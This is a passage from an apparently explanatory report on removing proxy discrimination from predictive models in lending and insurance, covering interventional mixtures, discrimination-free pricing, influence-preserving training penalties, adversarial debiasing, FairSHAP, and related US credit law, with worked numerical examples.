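Grabowicz and colleagues call this average an interventional mixture. Applicants do not have to reveal their race or sex, because the program computes a prediction for every value of the protected attribute and averages the results. The weights in this average are the same for everyone, whereas a blind model's implicit weights, P(z | x), depend on the applicant's other features.

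In the loan example, the full model is β0 − x1 − z. Averaging over race gives β0 − x1 − z̄, where z̄ is the weighted average of the race codes. As in the full model, the postcode has no influence and salary has a coefficient of −1. If race is coded as ±1 and the weights are equal, z̄ is zero and the result is the fair clerk's formula.

### The discrimination-free price

The formula predates the 2022 paper in which Grabowicz and colleagues published the method, though they later described that paper as the only earlier work to use such mixtures against discrimination. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, the economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that would be lost by banning contentious features, such as postcodes and credit scores. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) describe that procedure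 as essentially the same as their own in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, which adds a justification from probability theory and a way to make the prices cover the insurer's total costs.

An invented health-insurance portfolio of 589 policy-years and 112 claims illustrates the discrimination-free price. Women make up 45% of the portfolio, but 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers. The table shows claims per year.

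| | Women | Men | Blind price | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Smoking adds 0.027 claims a year among women and 0.007 among men. But the blind price charges smokers for an extra 0.053, because it uses smoking as a sign that the customer is probably a woman. The averaged price charges them for an extra 0.016, the average of the two real effects.

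The same thing happened when Lindholm and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 simulated policies in which 80% of smokers were women. The network without sex as an input produced higher prices for smokers because of childbirth costs, which smoking did not affect. If most smokers are men instead, the price computed without sex understates the risk of smoking, and averaging the full model over sex raises the price for smokers.

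### Choosing the weights

The simplest weights are each group's share of the population, P(z). Grabowicz and colleagues call the result the marginal interventional mixture. Under certain causal assumptions, including no unmeasured confounders, Lindholm and colleagues show that it equals the outcome expected if someone intervened to set the permitted features to x. They stress that the resulting insurance price is free of proxying even if those assumptions fail.

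Using population shares as weights can produce the wrong total. In the smoker example, the averaged prices cover 110.8 claims instead of 112. To correct this, the insurer could add the same amount to every price, raise all prices by the same percentage, or change the weights. A weight of 48.3% for women restores the total. With more than two groups, many sets of weights restore it, and Lindholm and colleagues choose the set closest to the population shares.

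Grabowicz and colleagues proposed another choice in 2023, the optimal interventional mixture. It keeps the full model fixed and finds the nonnegative weights, summing to 1, that minimise the average's error on the training data. Because the prediction is linear in the weights, the problem is convex for squared error, and standard software can find the best solution.

With two groups there is only one weight to find. Let g(x) = ŷ(x, 1) − ŷ(x, 0) be the gap between the full model's two predictions. If the full model is correct, the weight on group 1 that minimises squared error is

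π(1) = E[Z · g(X)²] / E[g(X)²]

This weight is group 1's share of the population, with each person counted in proportion to the squared gap. If the gap is the same for everyone, the weight is the population share. In the smoker example, the gap is wider for smokers, most of whom are women, so women get a larger weight.

| Rule for choosing women's weight | Weight | Smokers' price | Non-smokers' price | Claims covered |
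|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the portfolio | 44.8% | 0.200 | 0.184 | 110.8 |
| Correct total | 48.3% | 0.202 | 0.186 | 112.0 |
| Smallest squared error | 52.2% | 0.205 | 0.188 | 113.4 |

The choice matters little here. An insurer using the optimal mixture would still need to lower its prices by about 1% to match its costs.

The same formula works for several protected attributes at once, with a weight for each combination, such as Black women or white men. But five racial groups, two sexes and six age bands make 60 combinations, and the full model may be trained on little data for some of them.

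### What the method guarantees

The marginal mixture preserves the influence of the permitted features taken together. Write m(x) for its prediction. Changing an applicant's features from x to x′ in the full model, and averaging the effect over everybody's values of Z, gives

Σ_z [ŷ(x′, z) − ŷ(x, z)] · P(z) = m(x′) − m(x)

The right-hand side is the effect that the same change has in the mixture, so X has the same marginal direct effect in both models. Grabowicz and colleagues also prove that, for smooth models, using population shares as weights preserves the Shapley value of X, treated as a block, better than any other fixed weights.

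The influence of a single feature can still change. Suppose the full model contains a term x1·x2·z, where x1 is salary, x2 is postcode and z is race, and postcode and race have a correlation of 0.6. Averaged over people's actual postcodes and races, the term adds 0.6 to the effect of salary. The mixture averages over race separately from postcode, so the term disappears if the race codes average zero. Preserving each feature's influence requires a different method, which adjusts the model by numerical optimisation.

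Grabowicz and colleagues proved a stronger result for simple surcharges. Suppose the clean decisions are f(x) plus random noise, and discrimination adds an amount h(z) that depends only on the group. With enough data and a model that can represent this process, the full model converges to f(x) + h(z). Averaging then gives

f(x) + Σ_z h(z) · π(z) = f(x) + C

The mixture therefore recovers the clean function up to a constant C, which is the same for everyone. No method can determine C from the records alone, because the records would be the same whether the clerk overcharged one group by 2 or undercharged the other by 2. For squared error, this guarantee holds for both the marginal and optimal mixtures.

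The method also works when the records contain no discrimination. In that case h(z) is zero, the full model learns not to use Z, and the mixture is the same as an ordinary model. In the earlier hiring simulation, the method would therefore not favor long hair.

Ordinary training choices can break the guarantee. Suppose the lender regularises the full loan model with a penalty of 0.25 times each squared coefficient. The coefficient for race is then −0.74 instead of −1, and the coefficient for postcode is −0.12 instead of 0, because splitting the surcharge between them reduces the penalty. Averaging over race does not remove the postcode coefficient. The lender can avoid this by not penalising the coefficient for race.

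For classifiers, the scale used for averaging also matters. In the earlier example, the fair process approved loans with log-odds of x1, and the biased process added 2 for a favoured group. If the groups are equally large, averaging the full model's probabilities gives 0.69 at x1 = 0 and 0.84 at x1 = 1, so the effect of x1 on the log-odds is 0.87 instead of 1. Averaging the log-odds gives x1 + 1, which is the fair process's log-odds plus a constant. An analyst should therefore average on the scale where the bias is additive, if there is one.

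### When the bias is more than a surcharge

The guarantee does not extend to discrimination that changes how a permitted feature counts. Suppose the clean decision is u = x, but the records follow

y = x + z + xz

where Z is 0 or 1 with even odds. Group 0 gets the clean decision, x, and group 1 gets 2x + 1. The marginal mixture is

½ · x + ½ · (2x + 1) = 1.5x + 0.5

The added 0.5 is harmless because it is the same for everyone, but the coefficient of x should be 1, not 1.5. If x is associated with Z, the mixture induces discrimination. Similarly, if a clerk counted only half of non-White applicants' salaries, averaging with equal weights would count three-quarters of everyone's salary.

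Optimising the weights can make this worse. Suppose x has an overall variance of 1 and averages 0.4 in group 1 and −0.4 in group 0. The gap between the groups' decisions is 1 + x, which tends to be larger in group 1, so the optimal weight on that group is 0.7 and the prediction becomes 1.7x + 0.7. These weights are optimal for predicting the biased records, but here they move the model further from the clean decisions.

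A weight of zero on group 1 would recover the clean function exactly. But choosing that weight requires knowing that the decision-maker treated group 0 correctly, and the records don't show this. They would look the same if the clean process were 2x + 1 and the bias had affected group 0.

The method also cannot remove proxy discrimination already present in the records. If the records come from the loan officer who redlined openly, the full model gives race no weight, so averaging over race changes nothing.

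### When the permitted features nearly determine Z

Averaging over Z requires the full model to predict outcomes for combinations of features and group that may be rare or impossible. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records the type of college its customers attended, including girls' colleges. The insurer has no data on men who attended one, so the full model has no basis for predicting their outcomes. Putting all the weight on women would avoid the problem, unless the data also include boys' colleges.

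The insurer could drop the college data. It could also assume that the difference between men and women is the same whichever college they attended, but it has no comparison group to test that assumption.

Rare combinations cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the lender has 1,000 records and the clerk's rates include random noise of variance 1. In the full loan model, the standard error of the postcode's coefficient is 0.04 when postcode and race have a correlation of 0.6, and 0.22 when the correlation is 0.99. The estimate is still right on average, but the postcode could easily get a substantial weight in a single model by chance.

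A flexible model may also make little use of Z as an input if it can infer Z from X. Grabowicz and colleagues faced this difficulty with a neural network that classified hair colour in photographs, since a face usually reveals gender. They encoded gender as coloured boxes in the corners of the 128 × 128-pixel images, and the correction improved as the boxes grew, up to a width of about ten pixels. A developer who adds Z as one input among thousands should check that the model uses it.

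### Correcting features that discrimination has altered

When discrimination has also affected applicants' salaries, Grabowicz and colleagues apply the method twice. In the earlier example where salary is skills plus race, x1 = s + z, the lender first models salary from skills and race and averages over race, which gives a corrected salary of s + z̄. It then puts this value into the full lending model and averages over race again:

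β0 − (s + z̄) − z̄ = β0 − s − 2z̄

This nested version replaces a person's actual salary with a prediction, so it also removes differences that have nothing to do with race. Suppose salary is s + z + e, where e is an individual deviation, perhaps from working longer hours. For a non-White applicant with skills of 1 and a recorded salary of 0.5, the salary model predicts 1 − 1 = 0, so the deviation is 0.5. If z̄ is zero, the nested version gives a corrected salary of 1, which omits the deviation.

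A counterfactual mixture keeps the deviation:

1. Subtract the predicted salary from the actual one to find e.
2. Average the prediction over race.
3. Add e back.

The applicant's corrected salary is then 1.5 and the rate is β0 − 1.5, compared with β0 − 1 under the nested version. If salary affects other features, such as savings, the lender also has to adjust those to reflect the corrected salary.

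Keeping the deviation makes predictions more accurate, and in this example it reduces the mean squared error by the variance of e. But e contains everything the salary model leaves out. If an employer discriminated against some non-White workers more than others, the extra penalty would be part of their deviation and remain in the corrected salary.

Path-specific counterfactual fairness, an older method that Silvia Chiappa published in 2019, also corrects each feature along unfair causal paths while keeping individual deviations. It uses one group as a baseline and predicts what would have happened if everyone had belonged to that group along those paths. Grabowicz and colleagues object that the choice of baseline is arbitrary, especially when Z has more than two values, and that the method requires a full causal graph.

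In the salary example, using White applicants as the baseline gives a rate of β0 − s − e − 2, and using non-White applicants gives β0 − s − e + 2. The counterfactual mixture with equal weights gives β0 − s − e. Its mean squared error against the recorded rates is 4, compared with 8 for either baseline. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that the mixture is at least as accurate in any linear model.

That advantage is modest, because the predictions differ only by a constant, which a lender could remove by changing everyone's rate equally. The baseline matters more in non-linear models, where choosing one can help. For example, when y = x + z + xz, using group 0 as the baseline recovers the clean function, while using the marginal mixture does not. The basic method has the benefit of not needing a full causal graph, but the nested and counterfactual versions still require someone to decide which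 features discrimination has affected and what those features influence.

### Obtaining the protected attribute

Many organisations lack the data on Z that a full model requires. Lindholm and colleagues note that insurers seldom know a customer's religion or sexual orientation, and that customers may find questions about these intrusive or answer them untruthfully. An insurer that avoids collecting these data can only use a blind price, which allows proxying.

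*A new method for discrimination free insurance pricing and real-world impacts* (Richman, 2022) presented the neural network mentioned earlier, which needs Z for only some customers.

Lenders usually estimate race instead, according to Sharma. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses an applicant's surname and where they live to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. Sharma warns that such estimates can bias measurements of group disparities. When an auditor uses them to calculate a group's share of the people with a particular feature value, the result tends to be too close to the group's share of the whole population.

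Averaging can work with estimated race, but only under strict conditions. In the loan example, suppose the lender replaces z with ẑ, its expected value given the postcode and surname. The best prediction of the biased clerk's rates is then β0 − x1 − ẑ. The postcode gets no separate weight, and fixing ẑ at its average for everyone removes the surcharge. This works only because the surname adds information about race that the postcode lacks, while the salary adds none. If salary also helped to predict race, its weight would include part of the surcharge.

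Estimating race from surname alone would leave much of the proxy effect in place. Suppose a surname score and postcode each have a correlation of 0.6 with race and are related to each other only through race. The postcode's coefficient would then be −0.44 instead of −0.6, and averaging would not remove it. An estimate of race should therefore use all the permitted features that could act as proxies.

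### The law on training with Z

A lender that uses a marginal or optimal mixture charges two applicants with the same permitted features the same rate, whatever their race, but it used race in training to choose the formula that sets the rate. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors from discriminating on the basis of race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. That wording does not settle whether using race only in training is discrimination.

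Lenders have reason to be cautious about training on protected attributes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that ended disparate-impact liability under the Act, recounts the bureau's concern that such liability may lead creditors to consider protected characteristics when they develop policies, which the bureau regarded as contrary to the Act's purposes. The bureau was not discussing interventional mixtures, but a lender that trains on race to prevent proxying is considering a protected characteristic in much the same way.

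The rule also weakens the incentive to use the method. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A training file that includes race could look more like such evidence than a blind model, even if the blind model penalises applicants for living in Black neighbourhoods.

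Lenders still have reasons to control proxies. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to focus their compliance programmes on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, without abandoning disparate-impact analysis. The counterfactual mixture would be harder to defend than the basic method because it needs each applicant's race at the time of the decision to calculate their deviation.

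Insurers in the European Union may not use sex to set premiums, and they face a similar question. Lindholm and colleagues argue that an insurer may use all available information, including sex, to estimate its total costs, because discrimination can arise only when it divides those costs among customers. They present this as an actuarial position and do not claim that it matches the law in any jurisdiction. They also warn that collecting data on protected characteristics, or measuring how well these predict claims, could itself face a legal challenge.

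The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz suggest changing the law to resolve this conflict. Their proposals include requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected characteristics and to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables. An interventional mixture is one way to build such a model.

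## Penalising proxy influence in training

An interventional mixture preserves the combined influence of the permitted features but can still change the influence of a single feature. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore also proposed two training methods that adjust a blind model until each feature has about as much influence on its predictions as on the full model's. Most other fairness penalties have a different aim, such as making explanations similar for men and women or removing all information about the protected attribute Z. These penalties can change a legitimate feature's influence, which counts as induced discrimination if the feature is associated with Z.

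### Losses that preserve influence

A loss is a quantity that training makes as small as possible. Grabowicz and colleagues base one loss on the marginal direct effect (MDE) and another on Shapley values. Both compare the new model with the full model, and with squared differences they are

L_MDE(X) = E[(MDE_full(X, X″) − MDE_new(X, X″))²]

L_SHAP(X) = E[(E_Z″ SHAP_full(X | X, Z″) − E_Z″ SHAP_new(X | X, Z″))²]

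In the first, X and X″ are the features of two randomly drawn people, and the MDE is the average effect of moving from one to the other. In the second, X counts as a single player in the Shapley calculation, and Z″ is a value of the protected attribute drawn independently of X.

Each loss also has a version that treats the permitted features separately and adds up the results:

L_MDE^IND(X) = Σ_i E[(MDE_full(X_i, X_i″) − MDE_new(X_i, X_i″))²]

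L_SHAP^IND(X) = Σ_i E[(E_Z″ SHAP_full(X_i | X, Z″) − E_Z″ SHAP_new(X_i | X, Z″))²]

The pooled losses have a closed-form solution, the marginal mixture, because it preserves the influence of X as a whole.

The separate versions are harder because one model has to match several targets at once. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus its average, so a model that matched every feature's target would have to equal the sum of the targets plus a constant. But that model's own Shapley values might not match the targets one by one. For the MDE loss, a developer could get an exact solution by adding up the features' average effects, but this sum would omit all interactions between the permitted features, and in a classifier it could produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

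The pooled and separate losses can also conflict. The x1·x2·z term in the earlier full model adds 0.6 to the average effect of salary. The separate MDE loss is smallest when the new model keeps this 0.6, but the pooled loss is smallest when the term disappears, so no blind model can minimise both.

### OPT-SHAP and OPT-MDE

Grabowicz and colleagues minimise the separate losses numerically. They call the method OPT-SHAP or OPT-MDE, depending on the loss:

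1. Train a full model on X and Z to provide the target influences.
2. Drop Z and train a blind model in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of a classifier's error.
3. Starting from the blind model's parameters, repeatedly change them in the direction that reduces the influence loss fastest. This is gradient descent.

In the loan example, write the new model as b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2. Blind training gives b1 = −1 for salary and b2 = −0.6 for postcode. The full model is β0 − x1 − z, so the target Shapley values are −x1 for salary and 0 for postcode. Both features have variance one, so the separate SHAP loss is

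(b1 + 1)² + b2²

The loss starts at 0.36, all of it from the postcode. Its slope is 2(b1 + 1) = 0 for salary and 2·b2 = −1.2 for postcode. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leaves salary alone and changes the postcode's coefficient to

−0.6 − 0.1 × (−1.2) = −0.48

Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining coefficient, leaving −0.06 after ten steps. The MDE loss is twice as large in this example, so its first step brings the coefficient to −0.36, but its minimum is the same.

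The first step raises the mean squared error against the biased clerk's rates from 0.64 to 0.65 and lowers the error against the fair clerk's from 0.36 to 0.23. This is why the last stage omits the accuracy objective. If a developer minimised squared error plus λ times the influence loss, the postcode's coefficient would settle at −0.6/(1 + λ), which is −0.3 when λ = 1.

Grabowicz and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01 and 20 to 100 passes through the data. They chose both settings by performance on validation data. A developer who measures that performance as accuracy on biased labels may stop training too early, while the postcode still has some weight.

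Like the mixture, the method fails when the bias does more than add a surcharge. If the clerk counted only half of non-White applicants' salaries, both approaches would count three-quarters of every applicant's salary.

### The cost of calculating SHAP at every step

The full model's Shapley values need to be calculated only once, but the new model's change with every update. With 12 features there are 4,096 coalitions. Evaluating each one for 1,000 applicants against 100 background records takes about 410 million predictions per update. Grabowicz and colleagues used sampling to reduce the computation needed to measure influence, but still left the OPT methods out of their results for the Adult census data because it has so many features.

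Measuring influence in log-odds instead of probabilities could avoid most of this computation. A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so a feature's Shapley value on that scale is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. The calculation takes much more computation on the probability scale because the features interact there.

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also considered SHAP too slow for training. They instead used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Average training time on seven datasets rose from 4.2 to 8.6 seconds, a much smaller increase. However, their penalty has a different aim from the OPT methods.

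### Penalties that make explanations similar across groups

Wang and colleagues pair each person with the most similar member of the other group, then penalise differences between the two people's explanations:

loss = prediction error + α · (average difference between paired explanations)

With α = 0.5, average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%, and average demographic disparity fell from 0.191 to 0.122. But on the COMPAS reoffending data, disparity rose from 0.239 to 0.261. The average p-value from the earlier matching test rose from 0.158 to 0.917, where a value near 1 means that explanations for matched pairs are similar.

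Because this penalty depends on gradients, it misses some direct discrimination. In a linear model the gradient is the same for everyone, so the penalty is zero even for the clerk's explicitly biased formula, β0 − x1 − z. The experiments used nonlinear neural networks, and in those the penalty reduced the sensitive attribute's SHAP values almost to zero.

The strongest results for this kind of penalty come from Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*. They trained 960 models to classify skin lesions, with gender as the protected attribute, or to detect glaucoma, with race. Each model turns an image into a list of numerical features and adds up their weighted contributions to get a score. Because group differences in these contributions can cancel out in the score, Özbulak and colleagues penalise gaps in both, comparing only people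 with the same diagnosis:

loss = prediction error + λ_out · (gap in scores) + λ_attr · (gap in contributions)

They compared this loss with three existing penalties on outputs alone, on both datasets. In all six comparisons, adding the penalty on contributions improved the trade-off between accuracy and the gap in error rates between groups. The gap was 9.0% to 38.7% smaller than with the output penalty alone when they chose the fairest model with accuracy close to that of the best ordinary model. For skin lesions, the largest reduction was from 5.99 to 3.67 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points.

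However, the comparison gave the combined method an advantage. Each output penalty had five settings, while each combined penalty had 25, and Özbulak and colleagues selected the fairest models using the test data. With more settings to choose from, a method's best result can look better by chance. A more even comparison would give both methods the same number of settings and select among them on data separate from the test set.

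*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* provides the main evidence against relying on such penalties. It measures how much an explanation changes with the comparison group and penalises that change during training. On the Adult data, combining this penalty with one on unequal error rates reduced the difference between explanations from 0.191 to 0.054, but the gap in error rates fell only from 0.142 to 0.141. Across 140 models trained with various methods, the gap in error rates explained only 6% of the variation in explanation differences.

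In a separate experiment on COMPAS, the explanation penalty reduced the difference between explanations by 6% when used alone and by 24% when combined with the error-rate penalty. The error-rate penalty alone increased the difference by 14%. These figures may be unreliable, because the unpenalised model's explanation difference was 0.030 in this experiment but 0.193 in the main one. Three of the four models also had an AUC of about 0.98, which is implausibly high for predicting reoffending and suggests that one input contained nearly the same information as the outcome.

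The penalty on group words in Wang and colleagues' hate speech study was more successful, but it targets direct use of the protected attribute. A penalty on group differences can also discourage legitimate features. In a linear model, it penalises the use of any feature whose average differs between the groups, including the fair clerk's use of salary. Comparing only people with the same outcome reduces this problem if the recorded outcomes are unbiased.

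### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training aims to remove all information about Z from the classifier's output or internal calculations. A second network, the adversary, learns to recover Z from them, while the classifier learns to predict the outcome and make the adversary fail.

De Leoni and Padella (2024), in *Achieving Fairness in Predictive Process Analytics via Adversarial Learning*, applied the method to forecasts of how business processes will turn out. Their loss is

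loss = Δ(ŷ, y) − Δ(ẑ, z)

where Δ is a normalised error and ẑ is the adversary's guess. The minus sign rewards the predictor when the adversary guesses badly. The adversary itself must be trained to reduce its error, or it could satisfy the loss just by guessing badly on purpose.

One of the four case studies used 7,456 incidents from a Volvo support system to predict how long an incident would take to resolve. The protected variable was the country of the staff member handling it. Its average Shapley value fell from 112 hours to 9, while accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. For a hiring process, the magnitude of the value for gender fell from 463 minutes to 156, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.1%.

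In the Volvo case, the influence of the organisation's country also fell sharply, while the time since the previous event became more influential. De Leoni and Padella regard this fall as a success, because the organisation's country could have acted as a proxy for the staff member's. But the organisation's country might also have been a legitimate predictor, for instance if support teams in some countries handled harder incidents. The adversary cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only whether information about Z remains.

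The loan example shows how this aim conflicts with preserving influence. Suppose race is coded as ±1, the groups are the same size, and salary now has a correlation of 0.4 with race. Postcode still has a correlation of 0.6 with race and none with salary. The biased clerk charges β0 − x1 − z as before. The table shows the linear model that best fits the clerk's rates under each objective, with each penalty at full strength.

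| Objective | Salary coefficient | Postcode coefficient | Gap in average rates | Squared error against fair clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (blind model) | −1.40 | −0.60 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Preserve each feature's influence | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Hide race from a linear adversary that sees the rate | −0.69 | +0.46 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Equalise each feature's average contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

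A model trained with the adversarial objective closes the gap by giving salary less weight and charging people more for living in a wealthy neighbourhood. The fair clerk did neither, so the model induces discrimination through both features. Equalising contributions goes further and makes the model charge everyone the same rate. A lender aiming for demographic parity might accept either result, but neither matches the fair clerk's decisions.

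Wang and colleagues observed the same conflict in their experiments. When they optimised demographic parity on biased data, the models' decision process favoured the disadvantaged group, offsetting the bias in the data towards the other group.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, warn that strong adversarial training can suppress relevant information when group membership correlates with features that matter for the task. They wanted a hate speech classifier's explanations to match human annotators' reasons equally well for comments about different groups. The gap between groups has no usable gradient, so they instead trained the classifier against an adversary that predicted the group. A stronger adversary generally reduced the gap but made classification slightly worse.

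### Changing training records with FairSHAP

Some methods alter the data and leave the training procedure alone. Zhu, Bian and You (2025), in *FairSHAP*, use Shapley values to choose which entries in the training data to change. The values divide up a measure called discriminative risk, which is the change in a person's prediction when only the protected attribute changes:

DR = |f(x, z = 0) − f(x, z = 1)|

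The method first trains a model and matches each person with the most similar member of the other group who has the same label. It then calculates how much each of the person's feature values adds to the risk, compared with the match's values. If a value adds at least 0.05, the method replaces it with the match's value. Finally, the developer retrains the model on the altered data.

Zhu and colleagues tested FairSHAP on five datasets, using boosted decision trees. On German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, changing 1.6% of the training data reduced discriminative risk from 0.079 to 0.024, while accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 66.3%. Choosing entries at random from the same matched pairs reduced the risk only to 0.064, so choosing them by Shapley value helped. On a dataset of credit card defaults, it made almost no difference, with a risk of 0.0214 with Shapley values and 0.0217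 without.

Results for group disparities were mixed. Demographic disparity between the sexes fell from 0.181 to 0.156 on Adult and from 0.155 to 0.133 on COMPAS, but deleting sex from the COMPAS data reduced it further, to 0.108. Between racial groups in COMPAS, FairSHAP reduced demographic disparity slightly, from 0.144 to 0.134, whereas deleting race raised it to 0.207. However, the gap between racial groups in how often the model recognised truly favourable cases rose from 0.144 to 0.157.

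FairSHAP alters permitted features but does not target proxies. Discriminative risk measures direct use of Z, so it is zero for any blind model, including the loan model that penalises postcodes, and FairSHAP would change nothing in that model's training data. It also leaves the labels unchanged, so a model that relies less on Z after retraining may rely more on proxies to reproduce the biased decisions.

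### Sharma's feature correction

Sharma does target proxies, by adjusting a feature that fails the capacity test instead of deleting it. The adjusted feature is the original plus a correction calculated from the person's other features:

x_adj = x_p + g(x_other)

A neural network or a set of boosted trees learns the function g by minimising

capacity(x_adj, Z) + λ · (size of the correction)

The test measures capacity as the largest group share in any region. This value jumps when a person moves between regions, so training uses a smooth approximation. A smaller λ allows larger corrections. Z is needed to train g but not to apply it to new people.

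On simulated features with λ = 0.05, the correction reduced capacity by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had failed the test passed it afterwards. When these features were strong predictors of the outcome, their corrected versions kept 68% to 90% of the AUC improvement that the originals had provided.

Sharma also tested the method on Californian income records from Folktables. Low educational attainment was a weak proxy for belonging to the group recorded as "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the population. The largest group share was 0.294, which was enough to fail when the required strength of evidence was 3, but far too low to fail at the 19 used in the simulations. With λ = 0.05, the neural network's correction reduced this share to 0.161. Education had raised the income model's AUC by 0.0102, and the corrected version still raised it by 0.0079. Adding random noise instead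 had reduced the share only to 0.195 by the time the feature lost all its predictive value.

But the correction does not remove information from the model's inputs taken together. The final model receives both the adjusted feature and the other features used to calculate the correction, so a sufficiently flexible model can subtract the correction and recover the original. For example, suppose the correction in the original loan example, where salary was unrelated to race, adds 2·x1 to the postcode. The adjusted postcode's correlation with race is then 0.27 instead of 0.6. Retraining on salary and the adjusted postcode gives

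β0 + 0.2·x1 − 0.6·x_adj = β0 − x1 − 0.6·x2

These are the same predictions the original blind model made, so the gap between the groups is still 0.72. In practice, limited data or a simple model may prevent full recovery, but this reversibility may partly explain why the adjusted features remain so predictive.

Sharma acknowledges that several features together can still reveal Z. The correction may therefore help a lender show that no single input identifies a group, but it does not show that the model has stopped using the postcode as a proxy. To check whether it has, an auditor should change the original postcode, recalculate the correction and see whether the final prediction changes.

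## What removing proxy influence costs in accuracy

How much accuracy a model loses depends on the labels it is tested against. Lenders usually test a model on past decisions that they held back from training. If a biased clerk made those decisions, a model scores well by reproducing the clerk's bias. The table shows mean squared errors in the loan example, where postcode and race have a correlation of 0.6.

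| Model | Error against the biased clerk's rates | Error against the fair clerk's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Full: β0 − x1 − z | 0 | 1 |
| Blind: β0 − x1 − 0.6·x2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Averaged over race: β0 − x1 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. A lender with only its own records would conclude that averaging over race increases error by more than 50% relative to the blind model.

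### Cross-loss and resilience

In 2023, Grabowicz and colleagues proposed training on labels that may be tainted and testing on clean ones. They call the resulting error cross-loss:

cross-loss = E[ℓ(U, ŷ(X))], where ŷ is trained on Y

Here ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The right-hand column of the table is the cross-loss of each loan model. Resilience compares this with the error of an ordinary model û that had clean labels for training too:

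resilience = E[ℓ(U, û(X))] / E[ℓ(U, ŷ(X))]

A method has a resilience of 1 if bias in the training data does not harm it, and its resilience approaches 0 as the harm grows. The numerator accounts for decisions not being perfectly predictable.

Resilience also depends on how noisy the decisions are. If the fair clerk's rates have random noise with variance 1, the blind loan model has a resilience of 1/1.36 = 0.74. If the variance is 0.1, its resilience is 0.1/0.46 = 0.22, although its coefficients and the bias are the same. The measure therefore works better for comparing methods on one dataset than for comparing datasets, which was one of its intended uses.

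Both measures need clean labels, so researchers can calculate them only in simulations or on data whose labels they trust and then bias themselves.

### Simulated decisions with and without discrimination

The 2022 experiments by Grabowicz and colleagues came before cross-loss and used ordinary accuracy, measured on a held-out fifth of the data. They compared the full, blind and averaged models, OPT-SHAP and OPT-MDE with three existing approaches:

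- Reweighing gives training records different weights to reduce demographic disparity.
- The reductions method minimises error under a constraint, such as demographic parity or equal error rates.
- Calibrated equalised odds adjusts a trained model's scores to balance error rates between groups.

Every model was a logistic regression. In scenario A, which includes discrimination, the probability of a favourable decision is σ(X1 + X2 + Z + 1), where σ converts log-odds into a probability, and X2 is unrelated to Z. In scenario B, the probability is σ(X2 + 1), so neither Z nor X1 has any effect, and X2 has a correlation of 0.5 with Z. In both scenarios, the correlation between X1 and Z rises from 0 to 1.

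| Method | Scenario A (discrimination) | Scenario B (no discrimination) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | X1 gains influence as its correlation with Z grows | No bias to pass on to proxies |
| Averaged | X1 keeps its influence; accuracy stays high | Same as ordinary training |
| Reductions with demographic parity | X1 loses influence; accuracy falls | The irrelevant X1 gains influence |
| Reweighing and calibrated equalised odds | X1 and X2 keep their influence and accuracy stays high, but Z has influence too | Z gains influence; accuracy is lower than the averaged model's |

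In scenario A, the averaged model also had a lower demographic disparity than the blind model, although it is not designed to achieve parity. The OPT methods gave nearly the same results. The averaged model was slightly more accurate than OPT-SHAP and had a very slightly higher disparity.

A linear version of scenario A illustrates the rough sizes involved. Let the clean outcome be x1 + x2 and the recorded outcome be x1 + x2 + z, where z is ±1 and has a correlation of 0.6 with x1.

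| Model | Formula | Error on tainted labels | Error on clean labels | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | x1 + x2 + z | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Blind | 1.6·x1 + x2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.92 |
| Averaged | x1 + x2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Equal group averages | x2 | 3.2 | 1 | 0 |

The last model closes the gap by ignoring x1, and on clean labels it is as inaccurate as the model that discriminates openly. On tainted labels it appears far less accurate, because it misses both the effect of x1 and the bias. A study that tests only on tainted labels therefore overstates how much both parity and averaging reduce accuracy.

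In scenario B, the reductions methods became more accurate as the irrelevant feature became a better proxy. The same happens in the earlier linear example, where a constrained model subtracts x1 to cancel x2's association with z. If x1 is unrelated to z, the model cannot use x2 and its squared error is 1. The error falls to 0.50 when x1's correlation with z is 0.5, and to 0.28 when the correlation is 0.8. An ordinary model has no error in any of these cases.

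Scenario A suits the averaged model because the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in the favoured group. The test would have been harder if the bias had come from a clerk counting only half of some applicants' salaries.

### COMPAS, German Credit and Adult

Grabowicz and colleagues then ran the same comparison on three standard datasets.

| Dataset | Prediction | Protected attribute | Features most correlated with it | Trials |
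|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race | Age, number of prior offences | 30 |
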